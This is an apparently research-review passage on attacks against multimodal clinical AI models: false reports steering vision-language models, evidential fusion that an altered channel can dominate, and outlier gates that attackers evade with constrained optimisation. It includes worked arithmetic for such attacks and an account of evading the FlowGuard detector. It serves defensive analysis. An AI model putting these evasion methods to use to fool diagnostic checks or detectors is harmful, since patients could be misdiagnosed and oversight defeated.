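FundusExpert resisted the statement in nearly half of the cases where it was false, whereas a model that always believed it would have scored zero in those cases. FundusExpert deferred to the text less than GPT-5 did to swapped text, but the statement was a single sentence with no supporting detail. Even a neutral textbook description of one finding made the model more likely to report that finding. For example, describing bleeding lowered the share of drusen cases it recognised from 82% to 72%.

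When Park and Park asked the model to describe the visible abnormalities step by step, it recognised only 4 of the 50 cases of bleeding. They suggest the model may have written a description to fit the false statement. However, they did not test the step-by-step instruction without a false statement, so the instruction may simply confuse such a small model.

The result also provides little evidence about large models trained to reason at length. MC-CXR doesn't fill this gap, because it asked for a single-letter answer and set the commercial models to minimal reasoning. It is still unclear whether longer reasoning protects such models against false clinical text.

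### When one image changes the reading of another

Channels other than text can also distort a model's reading of an image. In *Trick-or-Treat*, Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired chest X-rays with photographs of the patient's skin, hands or face. They tested three of the newest models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon.

The test covers 40 diseases. For each, the researchers chose a real X-ray that suggests the disease and generated two photographs of the same fictional person. One photograph shows an outward sign of the disease, and the other shows a similar-looking but unrelated condition, often a harmless one. For example, an X-ray that suggests chickenpox pneumonia comes with a photograph of either chickenpox blisters or acne. Doctors checked the images.

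The models described the photograph, first on its own and then with the X-ray. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged whether each description included a significant abnormality that wasn't there or left out one that was.

| Model | Invented abnormality in unrelated photograph: alone | With the X-ray | Missed abnormality in matching photograph: alone | With the X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% | 10% | 2.5% |
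| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25% | 45% | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 45% | 7.5% | 2.5% |

Adding the X-ray helped when the photograph showed the same disease and was harmful otherwise. The signs that the models invented tended to fit the disease the X-ray suggested. GPT-6 Astra correctly described a harmless birthmark when given only the photograph, but called it bruising when also given an X-ray that suggested an injury. Each percentage is based on 40 photographs, and the increase for Gemini 4 Argon could be due to chance.

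No input in this test was falsified, since the X-ray is real and a patient with pneumonia can also have acne. These patients are discordant, meaning that their image and text are both accurate but suggest different diagnoses. The models made the two agree by misreading one of them.

When an attacker falsifies one channel, the model can use an intact channel to detect the false one only if it reads the intact one correctly. If a false X-ray also changes what the model sees in a genuine photograph, the two will appear to agree. Asking the model to describe each image separately, before it sees them together, would avoid this, but Banerjee and colleagues did not test that or any other remedy.

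The result doesn't show whether these models still rely more on text than on images. No published test seems to have given any of the three swapped clinical text, so the closest evidence is the MC-CXR results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Models that favour the image

Vision-language models do not always favour text over a conflicting image. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave four models everyday pictures with false captions, such as a dog labelled as a cat, and asked either what the picture showed or what the caption said. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision favoured the picture, often reporting its content when asked about the caption. LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL favoured the caption on some sets of pictures.

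The pictures showed common objects, which these models recognise far more easily than findings on an X-ray. The preference may therefore depend on both how a model was built and how well it reads the image. No medical study covered here found a model that consistently favoured the image over a conflicting report.

Hua and colleagues also looked for the cause by training simple classifiers on the models' internal features. These classifiers could recover the content of both the picture and the caption, and in the last layers they could tell almost perfectly whether the two agreed. The models therefore encoded the conflict but often failed to use that information.

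*MEDSYN* (2026) points to a related problem in complex clinical cases, where coherent clinical text drew a model's attention away from the image more than random text did.

As a remedy, Hua and colleagues amplified individual attention heads, the components that control which parts of the input a model draws on. They found one in Qwen2.5-VL that favours whichever channel the question is about. Multiplying its output by ten improved the answers on nearly all of their image sets. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a hospital using a commercial model over the internet could not apply it.

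A different approach is to retrain the model. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) proposes training medical models on similar-looking images with different labels, so that the same answer can't be right for both. This might make a model use the X-ray more and so resist false text, but it could also weaken the protection that reliance on text now gives against altered X-rays.

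## Fusion that weights each input by its estimated reliability

Many of the vision-language models in the previous section followed the text in almost every conflict, even when the text was false. A fusion step could instead estimate each channel's reliability for a particular patient and give more weight to the more reliable channels. This can help when a channel is noisy, but it may fail against an attack because the usual methods calculate a channel's reliability from that channel's own data, so anyone who alters the data can also change the weight.

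The optimised attacks in this section all come from outside medicine. The clinical models faced only random noise and missing channels.

### Fixed weights and weights for each patient

The simplest weights are the same for every patient. The Swedish cancer model in the first section, for example, gives more weight to channels that scored better on validation data. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object in *Trusted Multi-View Classification* that a channel's quality varies from patient to patient. An MRI scan may be enough to diagnose one patient, while another needs a PET scan.

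Each channel's own predicted probability is an imperfect measure of its reliability for the patient, because neural networks often assign high probabilities to wrong answers. A probability of 50% is also ambiguous, since it might mean that the channel contains strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all.

### Evidence, belief and uncertainty

Trusted Multi-View Classification (TMC) measures the lack of evidence separately. It treats each channel, which the paper calls a view, as follows:

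1. A neural network reads the channel and outputs one number for each of the K possible classes. These numbers are zero or greater, and the method calls them evidence, e₁ to e_K.
2. Adding 1 to each number gives the parameters αₖ = eₖ + 1 of a Dirichlet distribution. This distribution describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. It is flat when there is no evidence and has a narrow peak when there is a lot of evidence for one class.
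3. The sum of the parameters is S. The belief in class k is bₖ = eₖ / S, and the uncertainty is u = K / S. The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1.

Uncertainty in this sense depends only on the total amount of evidence, not on whether it favors one class. With three classes and evidence of (5, 5, 5), u is only 0.17, although the channel's evidence supports all three classes equally.

Dempster's rule then combines the channels. If channel A has beliefs Aₖ and uncertainty u_A, and channel B has beliefs Bₖ and uncertainty u_B, the combined values are

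bₖ = (Aₖ·Bₖ + Aₖ·u_B + Bₖ·u_A) / (1 − C) and u = u_A·u_B / (1 − C).

C measures the conflict between the channels as the sum of all products Aᵢ·Bⱼ in which i and j are different classes. The rule discards this conflicting part and scales up the rest so that it sums to 1. To add a third channel, the model combines it with the result using the same rule.

The uncertainties act as weights. A channel with no evidence has u = 1 and leaves the other channel's beliefs unchanged, while a channel with low uncertainty dominates.

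Substituting the definitions into the rule gives a simpler form. The combined evidence for each class is the sum of the two channels' evidence plus their product divided by K:

eₖ = e_Aₖ + e_Bₖ + e_Aₖ·e_Bₖ / K.

This formula does not limit how much evidence one channel can contribute. Dempster's rule is therefore more like the sum of logits in the first section than the average of probabilities, which caps each channel's influence.

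The networks learn from labelled examples how much evidence to produce for each class. One term of the training loss rewards evidence for the correct class, and another pushes evidence for the wrong classes towards zero. Han and colleagues apply this loss to each channel separately and to the combined result. The training data contain no manipulated inputs, so training does not prevent a network from producing a lot of evidence for a wrong class when someone has optimised its input to cause this.

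### A worked example with an attacked channel

Suppose a model distinguishes disease from health, and the patient is sick. The laboratory channel is intact and has evidence of 4 for disease and 1 for health, so its S is 7. Its belief is 0.57 in disease and 0.14 in health, and its uncertainty is 0.29.

An attacker alters the X-ray so that its evidence is 0 for disease and 48 for health. The X-ray's belief in health is then 0.96 and its uncertainty is only 0.04. The conflict C is 0.57 × 0.96, or about 0.55. The rule gives

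belief in disease = (0.57 × 0.04) / 0.45 ≈ 0.05,

belief in health = (0.14 × 0.96 + 0.14 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.29) / 0.45 ≈ 0.92.

The model would call the patient healthy. The attack supplied false evidence and also increased its weight, since more evidence of any kind means less uncertainty. The table shows how other states of the X-ray would change the result if the laboratory channel stayed the same.

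| State of the X-ray | Evidence (disease, health) | X-ray's uncertainty | Combined belief in disease | Combined belief in health | Combined uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (6, 1) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Uninformative | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Weakly attacked | (0, 3) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Strongly attacked | (0, 48) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

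The method works as intended when the X-ray is uninformative. But even a weak attack reverses the diagnosis, although the altered X-ray has higher uncertainty than the laboratory channel (0.40 against 0.29). The attack succeeds because all the false evidence supports a healthy diagnosis, while the true evidence is split. For this patient, any false evidence above 2 reverses the diagnosis.

A second intact channel with the same evidence as the first would raise that threshold to 6. The strong attack would still succeed, with a belief in health of 0.86.

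A doctor would get no warning from the combined uncertainty either, because it is lower under the strong attack than with the laboratory channel alone. *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which extends the method, proves that adding a channel never increases the combined uncertainty. The paper presents this as an advantage, and it is sensible for channels that have not been manipulated, since more data should leave less doubt. Channels that conflict do leave somewhat more uncertainty than channels that agree, but in the example the uncertainty is still only 0.025, compared with 0.013 if the X-ray had equally strong evidence for disease.

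The extended paper also proves a limit on how much harm an added channel can do, but the limit is low only when the model assigns that channel high uncertainty. In the example, an X-ray with an uncertainty of 0.9 could lower the belief in disease by at most 0.07. With an uncertainty of 0.04, the limit allows a drop of 0.55 out of 0.57. It therefore offers little protection against a channel that is wrong but has low estimated uncertainty.

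### Attacks that leave the model certain

The example assumes that an altered input can produce a lot of false evidence. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested how attacks affect the uncertainty estimates of four types of network that output a Dirichlet distribution, including EvNet, the type TMC builds on. Each network had a single input, and none of the data was medical.

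In the first experiment, the researchers used PGD to maximise the classification error without accounting for the uncertainty. They then checked whether higher uncertainty revealed which inputs they had altered. The table gives the results for small everyday pictures as the area under the precision-recall curve, out of 100. If the test used equal numbers of altered and unaltered pictures, as seems likely, guessing would score about 50. The lowest possible score would be about 31, when every altered picture looks more certain than every unaltered one.

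| Network | Small change (0.1) | Medium change (0.5) | Large change (2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 63.4 | 42.1 | 31.6 |
| PriorNet | 53.3 | 55.6 | 42.2 |
| DDNet | 55.8 | 57.3 | 32.3 |
| EvNet | 48.4 | 46.3 | 44.5 |

None of the networks detected the attacks reliably. Larger changes brought the detection score almost down to the minimum for PostNet and DDNet, even though such changes should be easier to notice. These two networks must therefore have assigned higher certainty to nearly all the altered pictures than to the originals, although the attack was not designed to cause this. Weighting inputs by estimated reliability would have given the altered pictures more influence.

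PostNet did better on a table of sensor readings, which is closer to a panel of laboratory values. It scored 99.0 for very large changes, probably because it models how common each combination of values is. It scored 36.9 for medium changes, so even PostNet might miss a careful edit.

PostNet and DDNet also detected FGSM attacks better than PGD attacks. A developer who tests only with a weak attack could wrongly conclude that uncertainty exposes altered inputs.

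In a second experiment, the attack targeted the uncertainty itself. EvNet had to distinguish the kind of pictures it knew from unfamiliar pictures of house numbers, and it scored 80.3 before the attack. Its score fell to 34.6 at a medium change when the researchers altered the unfamiliar pictures to look familiar, and to 21.7 when they altered the familiar pictures to look unfamiliar.

An attacker can make a false X-ray seem reliable, so that it overrules the other channels, or make a genuine X-ray seem unreliable, so that the model ignores it. The second attack is less powerful because, at worst, the model makes the prediction that the other channels support. That could still hide a tumour that only the X-ray shows.

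Adversarial training made the networks' classifications more robust but did not help them detect attacks. It also did not make any network robust on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### An attack on one of several channels

*Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of test on models that combine several channels, using six image collections. The channels were different descriptions of the same picture, such as its brightness values and its texture. The attack altered one randomly chosen channel per picture, using ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255.

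The table gives the accuracy of three methods in per cent. ECML is a later evidence-based method designed for conflicting channels. RDML is the defence that Wang and colleagues propose.

| Collection | Channels | TMC, unaltered | TMC, attacked | ECML, unaltered | ECML, attacked | RDML, unaltered | RDML, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE (faces) | 3 | 91.9 | 17.8 | 93.7 | 41.6 | 97.8 | 89.0 |
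| Scene (places) | 3 | 67.7 | 18.2 | 73.2 | 6.7 | 74.4 | 48.7 |
| Leaves | 3 | 86.8 | 21.0 | 94.6 | 54.4 | 97.9 | 87.3 |
| NUS-WIDE (web images) | 5 | 35.7 | 15.4 | 41.2 | 16.8 | 46.7 | 29.8 |
| MSRC (objects) | 5 | 92.4 | 72.4 | 92.4 | 80.0 | 99.5 | 89.1 |
| Fashion (clothing) | 3 | 95.4 | 31.3 | 95.2 | 18.3 | 99.0 | 91.2 |

On the face collection, ECML lost more than half of its accuracy, while its uncertainty fell clearly below the level for unaltered pictures. Wang and colleagues plot the uncertainty without giving figures, so the size of the fall is unclear, but its direction matches the worked example.

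Dempster's rule is not the only cause of the problem, because ECML has its own rule for conflicting channels and still failed. Two methods that weight channels by other measures of confidence did worse than ECML on the face collection, with accuracies of 18.8% and 11.3%.

Ordinary adversarial training raised ECML's accuracy under attack from 18.3% to 90.7% on clothing but lowered it from 41.6% to 7.5% on faces.

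PGD changed the extracted descriptions rather than the images, which made the attack easier than a real attack on a patient's data would be. But the test altered a randomly chosen channel, whereas a real attacker with a choice would pick the most damaging one.

### How RDML tries to repair the weights

RDML tries to clean the altered channel as well as reduce its influence. It first trains an evidence network on a mixture of unaltered and attacked data. This training also penalises differences between the predictions of the channels. RDML then freezes the network and uses it in the rest of the process:

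1. The evidence network reads a channel, and a further layer turns its output into a score between 0 and 1 for every feature. A high score means that the feature is probably unaffected by an attack.
2. RDML multiplies the features by their scores. This splits the channel into a part it treats as clean and a part it treats as altered.
3. A small network tries to recover useful information from the altered part, and RDML adds the result to the clean part.
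4. The evidence network assesses the repaired features again, and an attention step reduces the influence of any that still seem harmful.
5. Dempster's rule combines the channels.

The extra weighting in step 4 seems to contribute little. When Wang and colleagues removed it, accuracy on attacked faces was 87.8% instead of 89.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Accuracy was 51.6% without the pretrained evidence network and 5.4% without the split into clean and altered features. RDML's robustness therefore seems to come mostly from training on attacks and cleaning the features.

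The model's uncertainty remains a poor warning of an attack. On the MSRC collection, attacking one of the five channels lowered accuracy from 99.5% to 89.1%, yet the uncertainty hardly changed when the attack altered only a few channels. The paper counts this steadiness as a success, but it means the model made many more mistakes without becoming noticeably less certain.

The paper describes no adaptive attack on RDML. The test used the same kind of PGD attack as the training, with no added aim such as making altered features look clean. One result suggests that this attack was too weak. When its budget rose from 8/255 (about 0.03) to 0.1, RDML's accuracy on faces rose from 89.0% to 94.3%. A larger budget allows every change a smaller one does, so the best possible attack cannot become less harmful. PGD must have missed more effective changes, perhaps partly because the feature scores include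 a random element that makes gradients harder to follow.

The accuracies in the table are therefore upper limits on how well RDML withstands attacks. This hardly matters for TMC and ECML, since the attack defeated them on most collections.

### What reliability weights achieve in clinical models

Researchers usually develop reliability weighting for poor or missing data. Han and colleagues tested TMC by adding random noise to half of the channels, and it kept much more of its accuracy than the comparison methods did. An input full of random noise resembles nothing in the training data and may produce little evidence, so its weight falls.

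Palo and colleagues applied a related idea to patient data. Their model for detecting an enlarged heart turns the X-ray, the electrocardiogram (ECG) and the laboratory values into estimates of the same 32 hidden quantities. For each estimate μₘ, the channel's encoder also reports a precision τₘ, which is high when the estimate has a small variance. A separate small network gives the channel a reliability weight rₘ between 0 and 1. The combined estimate is

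μ = Σ rₘ·τₘ·μₘ / (1 + Σ rₘ·τₘ).

The 1 stands for a starting assumption that pulls the estimate towards zero. A missing channel simply drops out of both sums.

This works fairly well for missing data. On a second task, predicting death within 48 hours from four channels, the new model's AUROC averaged 0.798 over all 14 incomplete combinations. The best competing method, Flex-MoE, averaged 0.783 and scored lower in all five training runs. However, Flex-MoE did better on precision and recall, which matter because fewer than 3% of the cases were deaths.

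The reliability weights account for only part of the gain. In a separate comparison on validation data, training on incomplete data raised the AUROC for missing channels from 0.786 to 0.812. Adding reliability weights to that model lowered the AUROC slightly, to 0.810. The weights helped only when combined with a further training step that makes predictions from incomplete data match those from complete data. With that step, they raised the AUROC from 0.810 to 0.825.

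Missing data is also an easier case than noisy data, because the model is told which channel is absent but has to infer which one is noisy. With random noise in one of the four channels, the model's average AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.856, while Flex-MoE's fell from 0.869 to 0.859.

The weights responded inconsistently. The following values are for the enlarged-heart model. Effective precision, which is reliability multiplied by precision, determines a channel's influence.

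| Channel | Noise | Reliability weight | Effective precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values | None | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.758 |
| Laboratory values | Severe | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.769 |
| X-ray | None | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.758 |
| X-ray | Severe | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.757 |
| ECG | None | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.758 |
| ECG | Moderate | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.755 |
| ECG | Severe | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.745 |

The model correctly reduced the weight of the laboratory values by more than two thirds when severe noise replaced all of them with random numbers. Moderate noise in the ECG also lowered its weight, but severe noise raised it above the normal level. Based on these averages, the ECG's share of the combined estimate would rise from about 7% to 12%, even though the ECG was least useful under severe noise.

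Palo and colleagues also prove that a channel's influence on the combined estimate approaches zero as its reliability weight does. They point out that the proof holds the weight fixed, whereas in the model the weight depends on the same input as the estimate. An attacker who alters the ECG therefore changes the estimate, the precision and the reliability weight together. The model allows a precision of up to about 400, and an ECG with that precision and full reliability would determine over 99% of the result if the other two channels were at their average values. It is unknown whether a small change to the ECG could achieve this.

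The intensive-care model of Hooman and colleagues instead weights ten "routes" built from the X-ray, the notes and the structured record data. Three routes use one channel each, six use two, and one uses all three. Each pair of channels has two routes, one for each direction (notes interpreted in light of the X-ray, or the reverse). For each patient, the model calculates how strongly each route is active and how much it should count for each diagnosis, then multiplies the two to get the route's weight.

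These weights help when the data are intact. The AUROC for predicting death was 0.80 with the full system, 0.72 without the weights for each outcome and 0.71 without the activations. When a channel is missing, the model removes every route that uses it and redistributes the weight among the remaining routes.

| Channels available | AUROC for death |
|---|---|
| Record data, notes and X-ray | 0.80 |
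| Record data and notes | 0.74 |
| Record data and X-ray | 0.70 |
| Record data only | 0.76 |

Without the notes, the model did worse with an intact X-ray than with no X-ray. A good set of weights would have greatly reduced the influence of an input that made the prediction worse. The model had trained only on complete data, which may partly explain the result, but the result still gives little reason to expect that the weights would suppress a false X-ray.

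A false X-ray would also feed into six of the ten routes, including the three-channel route, which received the most weight on average. Masking the image removes these routes, whereas an attack would leave them active.

### Confidence and competence

The severe ECG noise shows the difference between a channel's confidence and its competence. Confidence is how certain the channel's output looks for this patient. Competence is how often the channel is right in similar cases, which developers can measure only by comparing its predictions with known outcomes. Weighting by confidence works as long as confidence rises and falls with competence. If a channel fails but its output still looks certain, the model does not reduce its weight.

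Fixed weights reflect how well each channel performed in validation, and an attacker cannot raise them by altering one patient's data. But they also stay the same when a normally reliable channel fails. A compromise would be to let the weights vary between patients but limit how much evidence any one channel can contribute.

The TMC example illustrates the effect of such a limit. Suppose two intact channels each have evidence of 4 for disease and 1 for health, and an attacked X-ray has evidence of 48 for health. Without a limit, the combined evidence is 16 for disease and 110.5 for health. If each channel's total evidence is capped at 5, the combined evidence for health falls to 13.75 and the model correctly diagnoses disease.

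A discordant patient might have a genuine X-ray with evidence of 48 for disease, while the other two channels each have 1 for disease and 4 for health. Without the limit, the model correctly favors disease over health by 110.5 to 16, but the limit reduces the disease figure to 13.75, so the model misses the disease.

The two patients have the same numbers with the classes swapped, so any weighting rule that uses only these numbers and treats both classes alike will be wrong about one of them. To get both right, a model needs other information, such as the signs of alteration that the odd-one-out detector checks for, or a record of how often X-rays with such strong evidence are right when the other channels disagree.

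## Outlier gates and attackers who stay inside them

Reliability weights only reduce a suspicious channel's influence, while an outlier gate excludes the channel entirely if it fails a test, and the model predicts from the remaining channels. A gate works well against a crude attack. In the first section's example, an attacker lowered the X-ray's logit to −6 while the laboratory values and the record stayed at +1.5 and +1. A gate that rejects the X-ray leaves a sum of +2.5 and a correct diagnosis. However, an attacker who knows about the gate can make a smaller change that passes the test.

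Direct evidence about attackers who stay inside outlier gates comes mostly from studies of power grids and of models that process everyday images and text. In the medical tests, the attacks targeted image-only classifiers or a reference database, not a patient's combined inputs. The patient examples use assumed logits, so they only illustrate the arithmetic.

### Two kinds of gate

A distribution gate tests whether a channel's input resembles the model's training data. For example, a developer could fit a statistical model to the features of ordinary chest X-rays and reject any X-ray whose features are very unlikely under that model. Such a gate can catch random noise, a corrupted file or clumsy editing, but not a false input that looks ordinary, such as another patient's X-ray. A scan altered with CT-GAN might also pass, because the software produces realistic tissue.

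An agreement gate tests whether a channel fits the other channels from the same patient. It can reject an X-ray swapped in from another patient, but only if the remaining channels contain information about the same disease. The odd-one-out detector learns this comparison from examples. A gate with a fixed threshold is cruder but easier to analyse.

### Adding the gate to the attack

Let gᵢ be the score that the gate gives channel i, where a higher score is more suspicious, and let τ be the highest score that passes. A gate-respecting attack looks for the change δ that achieves

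max L( f(x₁, …, xᵢ + δ, …, x_k), y ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and gᵢ(x₁, …, xᵢ + δ, …, x_k) ≤ τ.

This is the single-channel attack from the first section with one extra condition. Attackers often replace the condition with a penalty and maximise L − λ·gᵢ. A larger λ keeps the altered input closer to normal but usually makes it less harmful.

*A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes an attack of this kind on medical image classifiers. The attack first fits a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, to the features of normal images from the class that the attacker wants the model to predict. Each step then pushes the image towards the wrong diagnosis and its features towards a dense part of the mixture. The features come from several layers of the network, each with its own penalty weight. *Adversarial Medical Image with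 Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) presents a later version, which also keeps every pixel change within the limit ε.

An attacker's two aims, passing the gate and changing the diagnosis, largely coincide against a distribution gate, because features typical of the false class also tend to produce the false diagnosis. They conflict against an agreement gate, because the more closely a false X-ray agrees with the intact channels, the less it can change the result. An agreement gate should therefore be harder to defeat, but how much harder depends on its threshold.

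### How much room the threshold leaves

Suppose a model adds the logits of k channels and predicts disease if the sum is positive. The patient is sick, and the attacker controls one channel. The other k − 1 channels have a mean logit of m, and the gate excludes the attacked channel if it differs from m by more than τ. The lowest logit that passes is m − τ, so the lowest possible sum is

(k − 1)·m + (m − τ) = k·m − τ.

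The attacker can reverse the diagnosis if k·m is less than τ, but not if it is greater.

The patient above has logits of +1.5 from the laboratory and +1 from the record, so m is 1.25. With three channels, k·m is 3.75, which is above the gate's threshold of 3. The lowest X-ray logit that passes is −1.75, which leaves a sum of +0.75 and a probability of disease of 0.68. If the attacker goes any lower, the gate excludes the X-ray and the sum rises to +2.5, so manipulating the X-ray alone cannot flip the prediction for this patient.

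The gate does not protect a patient with weaker evidence. Suppose the laboratory values give +0.5, the record +0.3 and the unaltered X-ray +2. Then m is 0.4 and k·m is only 1.2. The attacker can move the X-ray to −2.6, which is 3 below the mean of the other channels and still passes the gate. The sum falls from +2.8 to −1.8, and the probability of disease falls from 0.94 to 0.14. Without the X-ray, the sum would have been +0.8 and the diagnosis correct. A smaller change would also work, because any X-ray logit below −0.8 reverses the diagnosis.

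The gate therefore protects patients whose intact channels already support the diagnosis fairly strongly. It does little for patients whose diagnosis depends on the X-ray, even though these patients are the main reason developers include it.

Adding channels helps only if they carry evidence. If a developer added four channels with a logit of 0 to the first patient's model, the mean of the intact channels would fall from 1.25 to 0.42. With seven channels, k·m would be about 2.9, just below the threshold, and an attack on the X-ray could succeed.

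The bound assumes that the attacker can give the X-ray any logit, which the perturbation budget may prevent. It also assumes that the gate never excludes an intact channel.

### What a tighter threshold costs

A lower τ leaves the attacker less room, but it also excludes more honest channels. For example, a discordant patient might have −1 from the laboratory, −0.6 from the record and +4 from an honest X-ray. The sum of +2.4 correctly indicates disease, but the X-ray is 4.8 above the mean of the other two channels, so a gate with τ = 3 excludes it. The remaining sum is −1.6, and the model misses the disease.

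The table compares three thresholds. For the attacked patients, it gives the lowest sum an attacker can reach while the X-ray still passes. The discordant patient's data are unaltered.

| Threshold τ | Attacked, other channels +1.5 and +1 | Attacked, other channels +0.5 and +0.3 | Discordant patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.75 | +0.2 | −1.6 (X-ray excluded) |
| 3 | +0.75 | −1.8 | −1.6 (X-ray excluded) |
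| 5 | −1.25 | −3.8 | +2.4 |

All three patients are sick, so a negative sum is an error. No single threshold works for all of them, because protecting the patient with weak evidence requires a threshold below 1.2, while keeping the discordant patient's X-ray requires at least 4.8. A threshold of 1 would also exclude the unmanipulated X-ray of the patient with weak evidence, which is 1.6 above the mean.

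The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. To protect a patient whose intact channels have a mean of m, the gate needs a threshold below k·m. In a discordant patient whose other channels have a mean of −m, a true X-ray can outweigh them only if its logit is above (k − 1)·m. That places it more than k·m from their mean, so the gate will exclude it. Any threshold that stops a false channel from overruling the others therefore also stops a true channel from overruling others that are equally strong.

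Exclusion can also lead to a wrong diagnosis when the evidence for the correct one is stronger. If the discordant patient's X-ray were only +2, it would pass a threshold of 3 and the sum would be +0.4, which is correct. The patient's actual X-ray is stronger, so the gate excludes it and the diagnosis is wrong.

*Hidden in the Multiplicative Interaction* (Rheude, Hegselmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic example of discordance. A patient with early pneumonia may have signs on the X-ray and in laboratory tests before the notes mention any respiratory symptoms. A gate that excluded the notes would do no harm, since the other two channels show the disease. Excluding a channel is most dangerous for conditions that only that channel shows, such as a small tumour on a scan.

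Developers often set a threshold by the false-alarm rate they will accept. Even when that rate is only 1%, the false alarms fall mainly on patients whose channels disagree. These patients may include a large share of those with a disease that only the scan shows.

### Two channels, and honest channels that look false

With only two channels, each is equally far from the other, so the gate cannot identify which one is false. If the developer always trusts the laboratory values, the attacker can alter those instead. The model could refer patients whose channels disagree to a doctor, which is safer but lets an attacker create extra work. A distribution gate can identify the false channel only if that channel also looks abnormal on its own.

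A third channel helps if it is independent of the others. If a doctor copies a false laboratory result into the notes, the notes and the laboratory values agree, and the gate may exclude the unaltered X-ray.

Even with three independent channels, a gate can exclude the wrong one. Suppose it compares each channel with the mean of the other two, and again excludes any that differs by more than 3. The laboratory values give +3, the record +0.2 and the unaltered X-ray +2, so all three pass. If an attacker moves the X-ray to −1.4, the laboratory values differ from the mean of the other two by 3.6 and are excluded, while the X-ray differs by exactly 3 and passes.

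| Channel | Logit | Mean of the other two | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values | +3 | −0.6 | 3.6 | Excluded |
| Record | +0.2 | +0.8 | 0.6 | Passes |
| X-ray (false) | −1.4 | +1.6 | 3.0 | Passes |

The false X-ray lowers the mean that the gate compares the laboratory values against, so the gate excludes them. The sum falls to −1.2, and the model misses the disease. If the gate had kept all three channels, the sum would have been +1.8. According to the bound, this patient should have been safe, since k·m is 4.8.

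Comparing each channel with the median of all three fixes this case. When only one of the three channels is false, the median lies between the two honest values or equals one of them. An honest channel within τ of the other therefore cannot be excluded. In the example, the median is +0.2 and all three channels pass. The attacker could now lower the X-ray further, to −2.8, but the sum would still be +0.4. The median does not help discordant patients, whose honest channels are further apart than τ.

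### False readings in a power grid

Power engineers dealt with the problem of good readings being mistaken for bad ones long before multimodal clinical models existed. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) describes earlier methods that repeatedly remove the meter reading that fits worst. These methods work when faults are independent, but correlated bad readings can make a good reading fit worst. Engineers therefore developed methods for correlated faults, but the paper shows that a well-informed attacker can evade those too.

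A control centre cannot measure every quantity in the grid directly, so it estimates the unknown quantities x from the meter readings z. In the simplified model that the attack targets,

z = Hx + e,

where the matrix H describes how each reading depends on the unknowns and e is measurement error. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best and raises an alarm if the mismatch ‖z − Hx̂‖ exceeds a threshold τ. It can choose τ to give a particular rate of false alarms.

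The attacker adds false values a to the readings and chooses them so that a = Hc, where c is the error they want in the estimate. The estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the mismatch becomes

‖z + Hc − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖,

which is exactly what it was before. No threshold can detect this attack, and lowering τ only produces more false alarms.

Suppose one meter reads the flow in line A as 10, another reads line B as 20 and a third reads their total as 30. If an attacker changes only the first reading to 15, the numbers no longer add up. If the attacker also changes the total to 35, the numbers add up again and the control centre accepts 15 as the flow in line A.

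Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on five standard test grids. In the largest, which has 1,122 meters, falsifying 10 meters was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity. An attacker who would accept any error, anywhere in the grid, needed 4. Attackers needed far more meters when these were picked at random, and those who controlled a random 30% of this grid's meters could construct an attack in about 60% of trials. The attacker must also know the grid's configuration, which power companies usually keep secret.

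A laboratory panel resembles the grid because a single channel contains several related values. An attacker can therefore pass a consistency check by changing pH, bicarbonate and carbon dioxide together so that they still satisfy the equation in the second section.

The attacker has less of an advantage when the gate compares channels. Someone who controls only the scan is like someone who controls one meter among several, and can usually avoid any mismatch only if no other channel depends on the quantity being falsified. This is the case for a tumour that shows only on the scan. If the tumour also affects blood tests, a false scan will disagree with them. But no exact equation links a scan to blood tests, and genuine patients vary a great deal, so the gate needs a loose threshold. This gives the attacker room to alter the scan undetected even when the channels share information.

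Autonomous driving is a closer parallel to separate clinical channels, but it provides less evidence about gates. *MMCert* cites the camera-only attack from *Fusion is Not Enough*, described earlier, and notes that the camera is considered the less expensive sensor to compromise. That attack does not show whether the attacker could also keep the camera data consistent enough with the laser scanner data to pass an agreement gate.

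### When hiding weakens the attack

Some gates have held against the attackers that researchers have tried. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) tests FlowGuard, a detector for models that take an image and text as input. FlowGuard compares three of the model's predictions for the first word of its answer, based on both inputs together, the text alone and the image alone. It flags cases where the relationship between these predictions is unusual.

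The attacker wanted harmful answers from the model rather than a misdiagnosis. When the attack was penalized only slightly for looking unusual, it succeeded 94.5% of the time, but FlowGuard detected it. With the largest penalty, its success rate fell to 6.8%. The attacker knew how the detector worked and could compute the model's gradients, but not gradients through the detector's final decision rule. Another search method might therefore find attacks that this one missed.

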